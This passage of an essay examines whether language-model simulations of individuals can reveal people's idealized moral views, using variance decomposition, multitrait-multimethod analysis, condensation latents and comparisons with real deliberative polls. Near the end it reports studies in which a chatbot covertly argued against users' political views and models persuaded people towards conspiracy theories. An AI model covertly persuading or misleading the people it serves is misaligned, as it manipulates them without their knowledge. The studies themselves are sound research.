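| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model without any information about the person. Twins given a full profile were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another, improved but was still low at 0.20.

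Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain the pattern by splitting each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Models predict the averages fairly well and the deviations badly. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the model's individual predictions. In a well-known study, twins based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later, but such a score can be high even when a model captures little of what makes each person different.

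People's inconsistency seems to explain only part of what the model fails to predict. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61% of the variation in people's deviations was stable, while the model's predictions accounted for about 5%. If the deviations are roughly normal, a person's earlier answer provides 0.34 bits of information about her later one, and her twin's answer provides 0.04.

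That small amount is real, since almost all of the relationship disappeared when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to the wrong people. The twins recovered about a quarter of the stable differences specific to a question when the topic was support for public policies, compared with under 1% on other topics. This is mildly encouraging for a question like Dana's, though stereotypes may also work best in politics.

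Newer models and more realistic output don't necessarily help. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted the deviations no better than the older GPT-4.1. Further training on human answers increased the typical spread of one model's predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the part that matched the right individuals fell by more than half. *Point of Order* (2025) trained simulated speakers on transcripts of public meetings, and human readers often had difficulty telling simulated excerpts from real ones. A simulation of Dana could be just as convincing and still misrepresent Dana.

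Profiles can even produce too much variety. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used answers to the same questionnaires to measure how far apart group members were before they deliberated. Members of real citizens' assemblies were 18.8 units apart on average. Five copies of a model were about 6.5 apart, and groups drawn from different model families were only 9.5 apart. When Flechtner assigned each simulated member values taken from a cluster of real participants, the distance rose to 27.7. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) similarly describes demographic profiles shifting models' moral decisions more than the same characteristics shift people's.

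### When a shared prior might be evidence

S has a reasonable defence. People wrote the training text, so if every model condemns cruelty for fun, the most likely explanation is that nearly everyone does. On this view, removing the prior would discard the best record we have of what humanity agrees on.

Some of the evidence supports this. Russo and colleagues found that models matched people well on dilemmas where people largely agreed. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models made choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and how often they favoured different values correlated at 0.99 or higher between every pair of models. The correlation with 47 human participants was also 0.99. However, these correlations compare overall profiles of ten values, so they could be nearly perfect even if people and models disagreed about many individual dilemmas.

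Agreement between simulators is evidence of agreement between people only if the simulators agree less often where people would disagree. Suppose people would converge after reflection on half of all moral questions, and two simulators give matching answers on 95% of those. If the simulators also match on 95% of the rest, their agreement is no evidence of convergence. If they match on 60% of the rest, a match on a question raises the probability that people would converge on it from 50% to 61%. Even if they answered the rest by independent coin flips, they would match half the time, and a match would raise the probability only to 66%. Agreement among more simulators would be stronger evidence, but only if their answers were independent on the questions where people would not converge.

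Current models often fail this requirement by giving one-sided answers to questions that divide people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models' answers to the Moral Machine, a worldwide study of whom a self-driving car should save. Larger models favour the same options as people overall, but choose them almost every time, while people's preferences are more mixed.

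The shared prior also reflects agreement among some populations more than others. According to *Training-Free Cultural Alignment*, models' answers resemble those of rich Western populations more than those of other countries, and a test of 19 models in 107 languages found weak agreement with most countries' measured preferences. Preference training can also shift answers in unintended ways. A conclusion that appears only after that training is better evidence of the views of the developer's raters than of humanity's.

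The wording of the request also matters. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models predicted that people would give more weight to loyalty as a relationship became closer, but the models' own decisions hardly changed. The same model could therefore give different answers to "What ought Dana to do?" and "What would Dana conclude?", particularly about whether she may put her own children first, and only the second question is about her idealized values.

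The hardest condition to check is that the text records what people think after reflection. Much of it consists of first reactions, and people can share mistakes as well as insights. Spiro compared the models' forecasting biases in five subject areas with those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are very few, but the result suggests that models inherited errors people already made. Idealization is supposed to correct such errors, so a prior that preserved them would be a poor guide to idealized value even if it recorded human opinion accurately.

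If S met all these conditions, Dana could learn from it what people in general conclude about giving. To learn whether she is one of the exceptions, she would need runs that depend on her.

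## Separating the simulator's contribution from the person's

A researcher can find out how much the runs depend on Dana by using a crossed design, which means simulating every person in every simulator several times. If one simulator were used only for Dana and another only for Ben, nobody could tell whether a difference between the verdicts came from the people or from the simulators.

### The crossed design

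1. Choose the people and the simulators, perhaps 1,000 engineers and five simulators. A simulator here means the whole package of model, prompt, helpers and the judge who codes the verdict, because a prior can enter through any of them.
2. Run each engineer in each simulator ten times with independent seeds. Each run needs its own conversation, because a model's verdict on one item can depend on the other items in the same prompt, as *Judged in Company* (2026) reports.
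3. Record a number at the end of each run, such as the percentage of income that the engineer ought to give.
4. Calculate the correlation between pairs of runs that have the same person, the same simulator, both or neither.
5. Use those correlations to divide the variation between its sources.

The last step treats each recorded figure as a sum:

figure = average + person + simulator + person-by-simulator + noise

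The average is the same for every run. The person term is how far Dana's figure differs from the average in every simulator, and the simulator term is how far one simulator shifts everyone's figure. The person-by-simulator term is any additional shift that one simulator applies only to Dana's figure. For example, one simulator might treat her gifts to her old school as generosity and another as loyalty. Noise is whatever changes from seed to seed.

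Suppose the terms are independent, and that the person accounts for 0.10 of the total variation, the simulator for 0.50, the person-by-simulator term for 0.15 and noise for 0.25. The correlation between two runs is then the sum of the shares for the terms they have in common:

| Pair of runs | Terms in common | Correlation | Mutual information, if figures are normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
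| Same person, same simulator | 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 bits |
| Different people, same simulator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
| Same person, different simulators | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 bits |
| Different people, different simulators | None | 0 | 0 bits |

The researcher infers each component from the correlations. Different people in the same simulator correlate at 0.50, which is the simulator's share, and the same person in different simulators correlates at 0.10, which is the person's. Subtracting both from 0.75 leaves 0.15 for the person-by-simulator term, and the remaining 0.25 is noise.

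Two-thirds of Dana's 0.75 agreement would be there for any two people in the same simulator, and very little of it remains when she is compared across simulators. Someone who saw only the 0.75 would probably still conclude that she has a fairly settled view.

A study with a single simulator is misleading in a different way. The simulator shifts every engineer's results equally, so its term drops out of comparisons between engineers, and the remaining variation is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.50. Two runs of the same engineer correlate at 0.25/0.50 = 0.50, but three-fifths of the repeatable variation between engineers (0.15 of 0.25) is specific to that simulator, and shuffling the engineers wouldn't reveal this.

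Adding more runs doesn't solve the problem. It removes noise, but even with unlimited runs, two simulators' averages for the same engineers would correlate at only 0.10/(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.40. Adding simulators works better, because their separate misreadings of Dana average out. If two panels of five simulators each ran everyone ten times per simulator, the panels' averages would correlate at

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15/5 + 0.25/50) = 0.74

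and two panels of 20 would reach 0.92. That calculation needs 40 simulators that misread people independently, which is a lot to ask of models that share so much training text. If they all misread Dana in the same way, the misreading counts towards the person's share.

The simulator's share is also hard to estimate from only a few simulators. With five, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between simulators runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, however many engineers take part.

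### Traits and methods in psychology

Psychologists have faced a similar problem. If a teacher rates a pupil highly for both intelligence and voice quality, the two ratings may match only because the teacher likes the pupil. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations in one table. For Dana and the other engineers, the traits could be how much they think they owe to strangers, to family and to animals, and the methods would be the simulators.

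Campbell and Fiske look for four patterns in the table:

- Measurements of the same trait by different methods correlate substantially.
- They correlate more than measurements of different traits by different methods do.
- They also correlate more than measurements of different traits by the same method do. An engineer's duty to strangers in one simulator should predict her duty to strangers in another simulator better than it predicts her duty to animals in the same one.
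- The traits are related to each other in much the same way whichever method is used.

Real data often failed these tests. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The children's ratings of *different* traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two methods' measurements of the *same* trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings alone would have shown a strong and consistent pattern, but most of it was probably a general impression of each child.

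These correlations compare people with each other, so they aren't affected by any shift that a method applies to everyone equally. They are good for detecting a simulator that represents Dana as a nice person and makes her generous on every question, but they can't detect one that makes everyone equally generous. This is why the crossed design also compares different people in the same simulator.

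Overlap between two methods raises all the correlations between them, including those between different traits. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend comparing the correlation for the same trait with the correlations between different traits. In one personality study they reanalysed, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at an average of 0.39 for the same trait and 0.16 for different traits, so there was some agreement about the traits themselves. The same comparison between two simulators would correct for a shared general impression of Dana. It would not correct for a stereotype about one trait, such as a shared assumption that engineers care little about animals.

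Campbell and Fiske also describe a case similar to training one model on another's outputs. Staff rated trainee clinical psychologists after seeing the trainees' ratings of themselves and their teammates. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.71, while self-ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.46. Campbell and Fiske list the staff's access to the earlier ratings as one of several possible explanations for the closer agreement, and they treat self-ratings and teammates' ratings as the most independent pair.

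If two methods of measuring a trait disagree, perhaps neither measures it, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing and people respond differently in each situation. A low correlation between simulators has the same possible explanations: all the simulators may be poor, only one may be good, or engineers may have no view about giving that is stable enough to find.

Later researchers called variation that comes from a shared measurement method "common method variance". In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) summarize seven reanalyses of earlier data. On average, traits accounted for 41% of the variation, methods for 24% and random error for 33%. They also explain that a method can hide a relationship as well as inflate one. For example, two simulators with opposite stereotypes of engineers might disagree about Dana even though both had picked up something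 real about her.

Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?*, argued that using the same method does not automatically inflate correlations, and that researchers should look for biases arising from particular combinations of method and trait. This seems right for simulators too. A model might have a strong prior about charity and hardly any about whether Dana should move closer to her parents, so it makes sense to estimate the shares separately for each question.

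Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the correlations in the original matrix mix real relationships with measurement error, and that the matrix came with no formal tests. The most natural statistical model for separating traits from methods often fails to produce a solution, or estimates negative variances, even on artificial data generated to fit it. Marsh and colleagues instead measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, estimate the correlations without the error, and test Campbell and Fiske's patterns on those estimates. Simulation makes this easier because a researcher can rerun Dana in the same simulator repeatedly and measure the noise directly.

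Marsh and colleagues also treat traits and methods symmetrically, since one researcher may want to study what another regards as a nuisance. Someone auditing language models would care most about the simulator's contribution and treat Dana's as noise.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable over a whole set, so it can't represent something that only part of the set shares. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for every subset of the observed variables. The same model can then have separate latents for a simulator's prior, Dana's own view and the view of a moral community she belongs to.

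*Condensation*, a forum post about the theory, compares latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to carry as little text as possible. If two notebooks contain the same facts, the clerk carries those facts twice when a visitor's questions match both. The clerk also carries unneeded text when a notebook has too many tags and a visitor asks only one question. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as many bits as the answers contain.

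Suppose two simulators each produce a record for Dana, Ben, Mia and Omar, and Dana and Ben belong to the same congregation. Each record is a list of yes/no answers. One answer depends only on the simulator's prior, one on the person's own view and one on chance. Dana's and Ben's records also have an answer that depends on their congregation's view. These sources are independent, and an observer considers yes and no equally likely for each.

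| Latent | Records it applies to | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Each simulator's prior (2 latents) | All four people in that simulator | 1 bit each |
| Each person's own view (4 latents) | That person in both simulators | 1 bit each |
| The congregation's view | Dana and Ben in both simulators | 1 bit |
| Chance (8 latents) | One record each | 1 bit each |

Storing the eight records separately would take 28 bits, but the latents take 15. Reading both of Dana's records requires fetching six bits, exactly as many as the two records together contain. Filing a latent under the wrong subset of records makes some questions require more bits. If the congregation's view were filed under Dana's records alone, Ben's would need their own copy, and reading Dana's and Ben's records from one simulator would take seven bits instead of six.

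The latents that apply to every record in a subset together form a natural latent over that subset if no other latent connects only some of its records.

| Records compared | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Dana in both simulators | Dana's own view and the congregation's |
| Dana and Ben, same simulator | The simulator's prior and the congregation's view |
| Dana and Ben, different simulators | The congregation's view |
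| Dana, Mia and Omar, same simulator | The simulator's prior |
| All four people, same simulator | None |

The last group has no natural latent because the congregation's view connects Dana and Ben but not the others. No group isolates Dana's own view, since any comparison of her two records also includes the congregation's view. The condensation can still separate the two views because the congregation's view also appears in Ben's records.

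Eisenstat proves a uniqueness result similar to the one for natural latents. If two condensations of the same variables both score well enough, then for each subset of the variables, the latents that apply to that subset or more widely contain nearly the same information in both. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* shows that a condensation's shortfall from a perfect score has two parts, dependence that the arrangement of latents fails to explain and uncertainty about the latents that remains after reading the records. These correspond closely to mediation and redundancy errors.

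The theory doesn't provide a way to find a good condensation. *Elementary condensation*, a 2026 post that tries the idea on language models, notes that the number of possible subsets doubles with every variable. With 1,000 engineers and five simulators, there are 5,000 person-simulator combinations, so nobody could check every subset. But the crossed design suggests starting with one latent per person, one per simulator and one for each community the researcher already knows about.

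Perfect condensation is also sometimes impossible. Suppose each simulator either reports everyone's view correctly or reverses it, and the observer has no idea which. If two such simulators each give a verdict for Dana and Ben, any three of the four verdicts look like independent coin flips. Yet those three determine the fourth, because if Dana and Ben match in one simulator they must match in the other. No two verdicts share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared latent, even though the four are related. The crossed design would do no better, since it would attribute all the variation to the person-by-simulator term.

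### Controls that change what the simulator receives

Neither the crossed design nor condensation can show whether the part that stays the same for Dana across simulators comes from her particular history or from a stereotype that all the simulators apply to people like her. Changing the profiles can help distinguish the two.

| Control | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | Verdicts differ from those with profiles | Dana's verdict appears without her |
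| Scrambled profiles | Verdicts change with the details of the profile | Verdicts stay the same |
| Invented people with a planted value | The method recovers the value, even when it opposes the simulator's prior | It recovers only values that the simulator already favours |
| Invented people with no planted value | The method finds no personal latent | It finds stable personal views |
| Simulators trained on different text | They agree about the same people | Agreement falls as the training texts overlap less |

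The easiest control is to run the simulator without Dana's profile. A result that matches the one with the profile is not conclusive, since Dana may hold the view that the simulator attributes to everyone.

Swapping Dana's whole profile with Ben's shows only whether the simulator uses profiles. A stricter test scrambles her profile by keeping her age, income and politics and replacing everything else with the answers of another engineer who matches her on those three. One simulator could receive Dana's real profile and another the scrambled one. If the share of variation common to the two simulators then fell from 0.10 to 0.08, demographic facts would be enough to produce most of what looked personal, and only 0.02 would depend on anything more specific.

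A related check uses a fact about the engineers that none of the simulators were given. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) considers several measurements that supposedly reflect one underlying factor. If an outside variable is related to the measurements only through that factor, it should shift each measurement in proportion to how strongly that measurement responds to the factor. Suppose one simulator's figures respond twice as strongly as another's to whatever they have in common. If engineers from religious homes average 2 points higher in the less responsive simulator, they should average 4 points higher in the other. If they average only 1 point higher there, a single shared factor can't explain the results. Passing the test proves much less, because a stereotype shared by the simulators could also produce the right proportions.

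**Planted values.** The researcher invents a person who follows a rule, such as always putting strangers' urgent needs before her own comfort, and writes a profile of past decisions that fit it. The profile shouldn't state the rule or the verdict, since a simulator could then just repeat what it was given. Cases where the planted value conflicts with the simulator's prior are the most informative. Telling one simulator to favour a particular verdict for everyone is also a useful test. The method should attribute that verdict to the simulator and not to the people.

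*Elementary condensation* ran a test of this kind. It planted seven yes/no features in artificial data, each present 15% of the time, and tried to recover them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. The result came 86% of the way to the best possible score and correctly indicated the 15% rate. In three other tests, where there was nothing to find, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of the score for finding nothing. But when the shared feature was a choice among 50 words instead of a yes or no, the autoencoder did worse than a much older statistical technique. A method that recovers a planted yes/no value might likewise miss a value with many gradations, so the planted values should resemble the ones the researcher hopes to find.

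In the test with no planted value, coin flips determine the invented person's decisions. Random decisions can form a pattern by accident, and every simulator might read the same pattern into them. Giving each simulator different random decisions for the same person avoids this. Any personal view that the method still finds must come from elsewhere, such as the invented person's name or job. The size of that false finding is a useful baseline for judging results about real people.

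Agreement between simulators would be more impressive if one of them were trained only on older books, or mainly in another language. That model would probably also be weaker and noisier, and noise alone lowers correlations. To correct for this, the researcher can divide the correlation between two simulators by the square root of the product of their repeatabilities. A simulator's repeatability is the correlation between two of its runs of the same engineer. In the worked example, each simulator has a repeatability of 0.50, and single runs in different simulators correlate at 0.20 across engineers (0.10/0.50), so the corrected correlation is 0.40. If a noisier model had a repeatability of 0.25, its raw correlation with one of the others would be only 0.14, even if it represented the engineers equally well.

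### A prior that every simulator shares

None of these methods can separate a prior common to all simulators from a value common to all people. Both affect every run in the same way, so in the crossed design they are part of the average.

Suppose every real person would conclude after reflection that people like Dana ought to give *v* percent of their income, and that all simulators push the figure up by *u* percentage points. The average over all simulated runs is v + u. If the average is 10%, each of these explanations fits equally well:

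| What people would conclude (v) | Push shared by all simulators (u) | Average in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 4% | +6 | 10% |
| 16% | −6 | 10% |

Adding any amount to v and subtracting the same amount from u leaves the simulated figure unchanged for every person, simulator and seed. All the explanations therefore assign the same probability to any set of simulated results. By Bayes' theorem, those results can't change anyone's relative confidence in the explanations. A researcher who initially thought the first row three times as likely as the second should still think so after a million runs.

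The controls have the same limitation, because they are runs of the same programs. A program's response to an empty, scrambled or invented profile doesn't depend on what real people would conclude. A planted-value test might show that the simulators can represent someone who rejects the usual view of charity, but it can't show whether a real person like that would still reject it after years of reflection.

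One could still defend the common prior as a record of what people agree on, but that depends on how closely the training text reflects their considered views, which running the simulators doesn't show. If every simulator has the same stereotype of Dana, running them also doesn't show how closely her own share reflects her considered views.

Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem doesn't separate the simulator's contribution from the person's either. Suppose every simulated run ends in the same verdict, which Alice and Bob haven't yet seen. Alice calls this natural latent humanity's shared value, and Bob calls it the simulators' shared prior. The theorem lets them translate perfectly between their theories, but they can still disagree completely about where the verdict came from. The statistician Brian Everitt, quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp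 Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), made a similar point about latent variables in general, writing that they contain nothing beyond the observed variables and the model that somebody specified.

Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. The psychologist Philip Vernon had estimated that 61% of the systematic variation in the scores came from a general factor common to both subjects and to both verbal and pictorial questions. The factor might have reflected real ability, perhaps from experience in a workshop. But all the tests were multiple-choice, and some people may have tried harder or been better at taking tests. Campbell and Fiske thought the factor couldn't be interpreted without adding less similar subjects and more varied methods. For Dana's question, the obvious method to add is deliberation by real people.

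## Checking simulated results against deliberations that people carry out

Nobody can watch Dana reflect for a thousand years, but a researcher could pay a few thousand engineers to read and argue for a weekend, or for six months, and record what they conclude. Although each engineer would still deliberate only once, the researcher could check how often their actual conclusions match those from the simulated deliberations.

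The real verdict, Y, can therefore join the simulated batches as another variable. Let Λ be the majority verdict in an engineer's first batch of simulated runs, and let X₂ be her second batch. The two conditions become

H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε and I(X₂;Y|Λ) ≤ ε

The first condition is that the real verdict reveals the latent. The second is that, once the latent is known, the other simulated runs add almost no information about the real verdict. With many engineers, one real outcome per engineer is enough to estimate the error in each condition.

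The researcher should publish her predictions before anyone starts deliberating, and test them on engineers whose data she didn't use to choose the simulator. She also needs to know how small ε could be. A single real deliberation is noisy, so even a perfect simulation of Dana's settled view would sometimes fail to predict the verdict Dana reaches.

### Asking people the same question twice

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people twice, six to eight days apart, whether someone should cause one death to save five lives in each of six dilemmas. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

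These reversals suggest a limit on how accurately any simulator can predict people's answers. Suppose the reversals are random slips around a settled view, and yes and no are equally common. Each answer then has about a 7.6% chance of differing from the person's settled view, so a simulator that predicted every settled view correctly would match 92% of single answers. One answer would leave 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the person's settled view.

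Reasons seem to explain few of the changes. Only about 17% of the first round of changes came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds. When 241 participants returned for a third round, those who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again, whereas a change made for a good reason ought to last.

But noise around a settled view would produce the same pattern, and so would a population in which some people are evenly split. In the earlier examples of both, a person who had changed once would have about eight times the odds of changing again. Three rounds aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

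Dilemmas about sacrificing people are unusual, but Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found that agreement with general moral statements was about as unstable as judgments about those dilemmas. Stability improved slightly with repetition in the three-round study, where the correlation between the second and third rounds rose to 0.74, but people may have remembered their answers. More than half of the participants reported neither thinking about the dilemmas nor discussing them between sessions, so the study mostly measured the stability of quick judgments.

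### Order effects among philosophers

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection and training make judgments steadier. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, and pushing or dropping someone in front of it.

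When the diversion was paired with pushing, 24% of participants gave both acts the same moral rating if they saw the diversion first, compared with 45% if they saw pushing first. Half the participants were told to weigh arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect was no smaller. Order affected philosophers no less than other academics. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the acts the same if they saw the diversion first, compared with 56% if they saw pushing first.

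Each participant saw only one order, but the two percentages set a minimum on the share of people whose judgments would differ between orders. Leaving aside sampling error, at least 30% of the ethics specialists would have classified the cases differently in the other order. In another test, 79% of philosophers chose a risky rescue plan when the description gave the number of deaths, but only 32% did when it gave the number of lives saved. At least 47% would therefore have chosen differently under the other description.

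The median time on the first boxcar case was only 98 seconds in the reflective group, so these results don't show what six months would do. In one sign of greater stability, the order of the cases hardly affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect. However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found a larger shift in an earlier study. It would make sense to record Dana's principles as well as her verdicts and see which vary less.

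A good simulator should reproduce these inconsistencies. If simulated philosophers gave the same answer in every order, the simulation would misrepresent how real philosophers answer.

### Groups that start alike

A researcher can't reset one person, but she can randomly divide a crowd into groups that start out nearly identical and let each develop separately, so that each group's history is one real run of a collective procedure.

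In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had 14,341 people choose which of 48 unknown songs to download. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen. The rest were assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly in any world, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

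In a second experiment, the researchers made popularity more visible by listing the songs in order of downloads. Success became more unequal within each world and less predictable between worlds. Someone looking for a natural latent could easily be misled if she split the members of a single world into two batches. The batches would agree strongly about which songs were best, but much of that agreement would come from the choices of the first few listeners.

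Macy, Deri and colleagues found the same thing in politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They assigned 2,271 Democrats and Republicans to ten worlds and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in some worlds and less favourable in others.

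Any two of these worlds differed 49% of the time over which party favoured an issue, so knowing the answer in one was essentially no help in predicting the answer in the other. The gap between the parties among the first ten participants correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the worlds without influence correlated at only 0.18 with the gap in the influenced ones. If the gaps are normally distributed, the first ten participants provide 0.43 bits of information about the gap among those who followed, while the parties' independent opinions provide 0.02 bits about the gap in the influenced worlds.

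Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people had a view, and they don't doubt that deep commitments affect opinions on familiar controversies. Dana's question probably falls between these two kinds of issue, because most people have views about family and fairness but few have considered a duty to give exactly 10%.

The second experiment by Macy and colleagues, with 2,310 people, is more encouraging. Participants first chose an explanation for their party's position and tried to predict which party would agree. Independent opinions then had a correlation of 0.69 with the results, compared with 0.42 for the first ten participants. The researchers suspect that the explanation task drew attention to the issue itself. If so, even a little thought about reasons can make a group's outcome depend less on who speaks first.

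The evidence on whether more time helps is mixed. A later analysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that the music worlds were converging towards the world without influence, but Macy and colleagues found no convergence. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Music listeners saw exact download counts, so each download of a neglected song made it look better to the next listener. Participants in the political study saw only which party was ahead, which a few dissenters couldn't change.

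*Leading the Herd Astray* tested whether songs could recover their popularity after 12,207 listeners were shown reversed popularity rankings. Most songs kept their false rankings, but the very best eventually recovered. A group deliberating about charity might also correct an early mistake if its members keep hearing new reasons, rather than only which side is winning.

### Real and simulated deliberative polls

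A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, lets them study balanced briefings and discuss the issues, then surveys them again. *America in One Room* did this with 526 registered US voters in 2019. Its organizers also surveyed a control group that didn't attend, which helps separate the effects of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) simulated each participant from 13 demographic facts and gave the simulated participants balanced briefings. The full sample was used for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and 100 simulated people for each of the other models. The table shows the average change in hostility towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 10.

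| Who deliberated | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |

Three models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, one barely moved, and one moved the wrong way. Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times as much as among real people who had spent days discussing politics. Gemini therefore showed more than half of its apparent response to the political arguments without being given them.

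Real participants had discussions and expert sessions that the models lacked, so the comparison isn't exact. Adding simulated discussion helped GPT-5.1 but made Gemini's exaggeration worse. Wali and Tayyab suggest testing a model against a small real poll before using it, and scaling down the opinion changes it predicts if they are too large. Scaling might correct the average change, but it can't make the model change the right individuals' opinions, and the corrected model would need to be tested on new people.

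The Korean poll on two nuclear reactors shows why one matching result isn't enough. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. When Jang and colleagues simulated the panel with Qwen-3.8-flash, support fell from 89.0% to 61.4% and then to 43.0%. A researcher who checked only the middle stage would have thought the simulation was very accurate, even though its support fell sharply over the three stages while the real panel's rose slightly.

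After the simulated debates, the six models' figures differed from the panel's by 10 to 29 percentage points. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 2.2 points. A simulator should therefore have to beat that forecast before anyone claims it predicts deliberation. However, a total can stay stable while many people change their minds in opposite directions, and the organizers didn't release the individual answers from the later surveys, which would show whether this happened.

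Jang and colleagues also tested whether simulated people agree with each other more than real people do. In a separate environmental survey, two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, while two simulated people did so 46% to 47% of the time.

### Who does the arguing

The influence of early participants raises a similar concern about tutors and other helpers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

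The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so participants encountered much less argument than eight weeks of access suggests. A study of deliberation should therefore record how much people argue as well as how many weeks pass. If every run includes the same persuasive tutor, that tutor could create much of the agreement among the runs in an afternoon.

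The tutor's skill matters too, and it varies between models. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, a task uncomfortably close to Dana's question. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

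Some of this influence may belong in idealization. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points even when the AI was not told to persuade and simply supplied facts and counterarguments. An AI told to persuade without evidence was much less effective, so people were apparently responding to evidence.

People can also respond to bad evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, but they were much less effective at promoting conspiracies when instructed to use only accurate information. Accuracy offers less protection on Dana's question, because a tutor could make a strong case for either answer using only true statements.

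Conversation with a model may also change a population's opinions differently than deliberation among people does. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations on 65 policy questions with earlier deliberative polls. On the questions from *America in One Room*, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the original poll but rose by 0.11 after conversations with a model. A researcher who replaced group discussion with individual AI tutors could therefore miss convergence that the discussion would have produced.

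The best precaution is to randomly assign tutors with opposing opinions. If Dana's group and a group whose tutor holds the opposite opinion reach similar verdicts, neither tutor's influence can easily explain the match.

### From six months to a thousand years

Even excellent predictions of six-month deliberations would be far from enough to validate simulations of idealized ones. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the danger of such extrapolation with a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are so closely related there that any one can stand in for the others. If the town starts to get rain, one no longer reliably indicates the rest.

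Armstrong argues that measures of human values could fail in the same way. In everyday life, what people choose, what they say they want, what they regret and what they would endorse after reflection often agree. A powerful AI could put people in circumstances where these measures conflict, and some of those circumstances would be desirable, such as a world without absolute poverty. Deciding which measure to follow would then require a theory of what they were supposed to measure.

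In the two-weather town, whether it is snowing is a nearly perfect natural latent over the four readings. This depends on the town's weather as well as on the instruments. Similarly, a latent over six-month deliberations depends on the conditions people encounter during those six months. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives no guarantee about deliberations from a different distribution.

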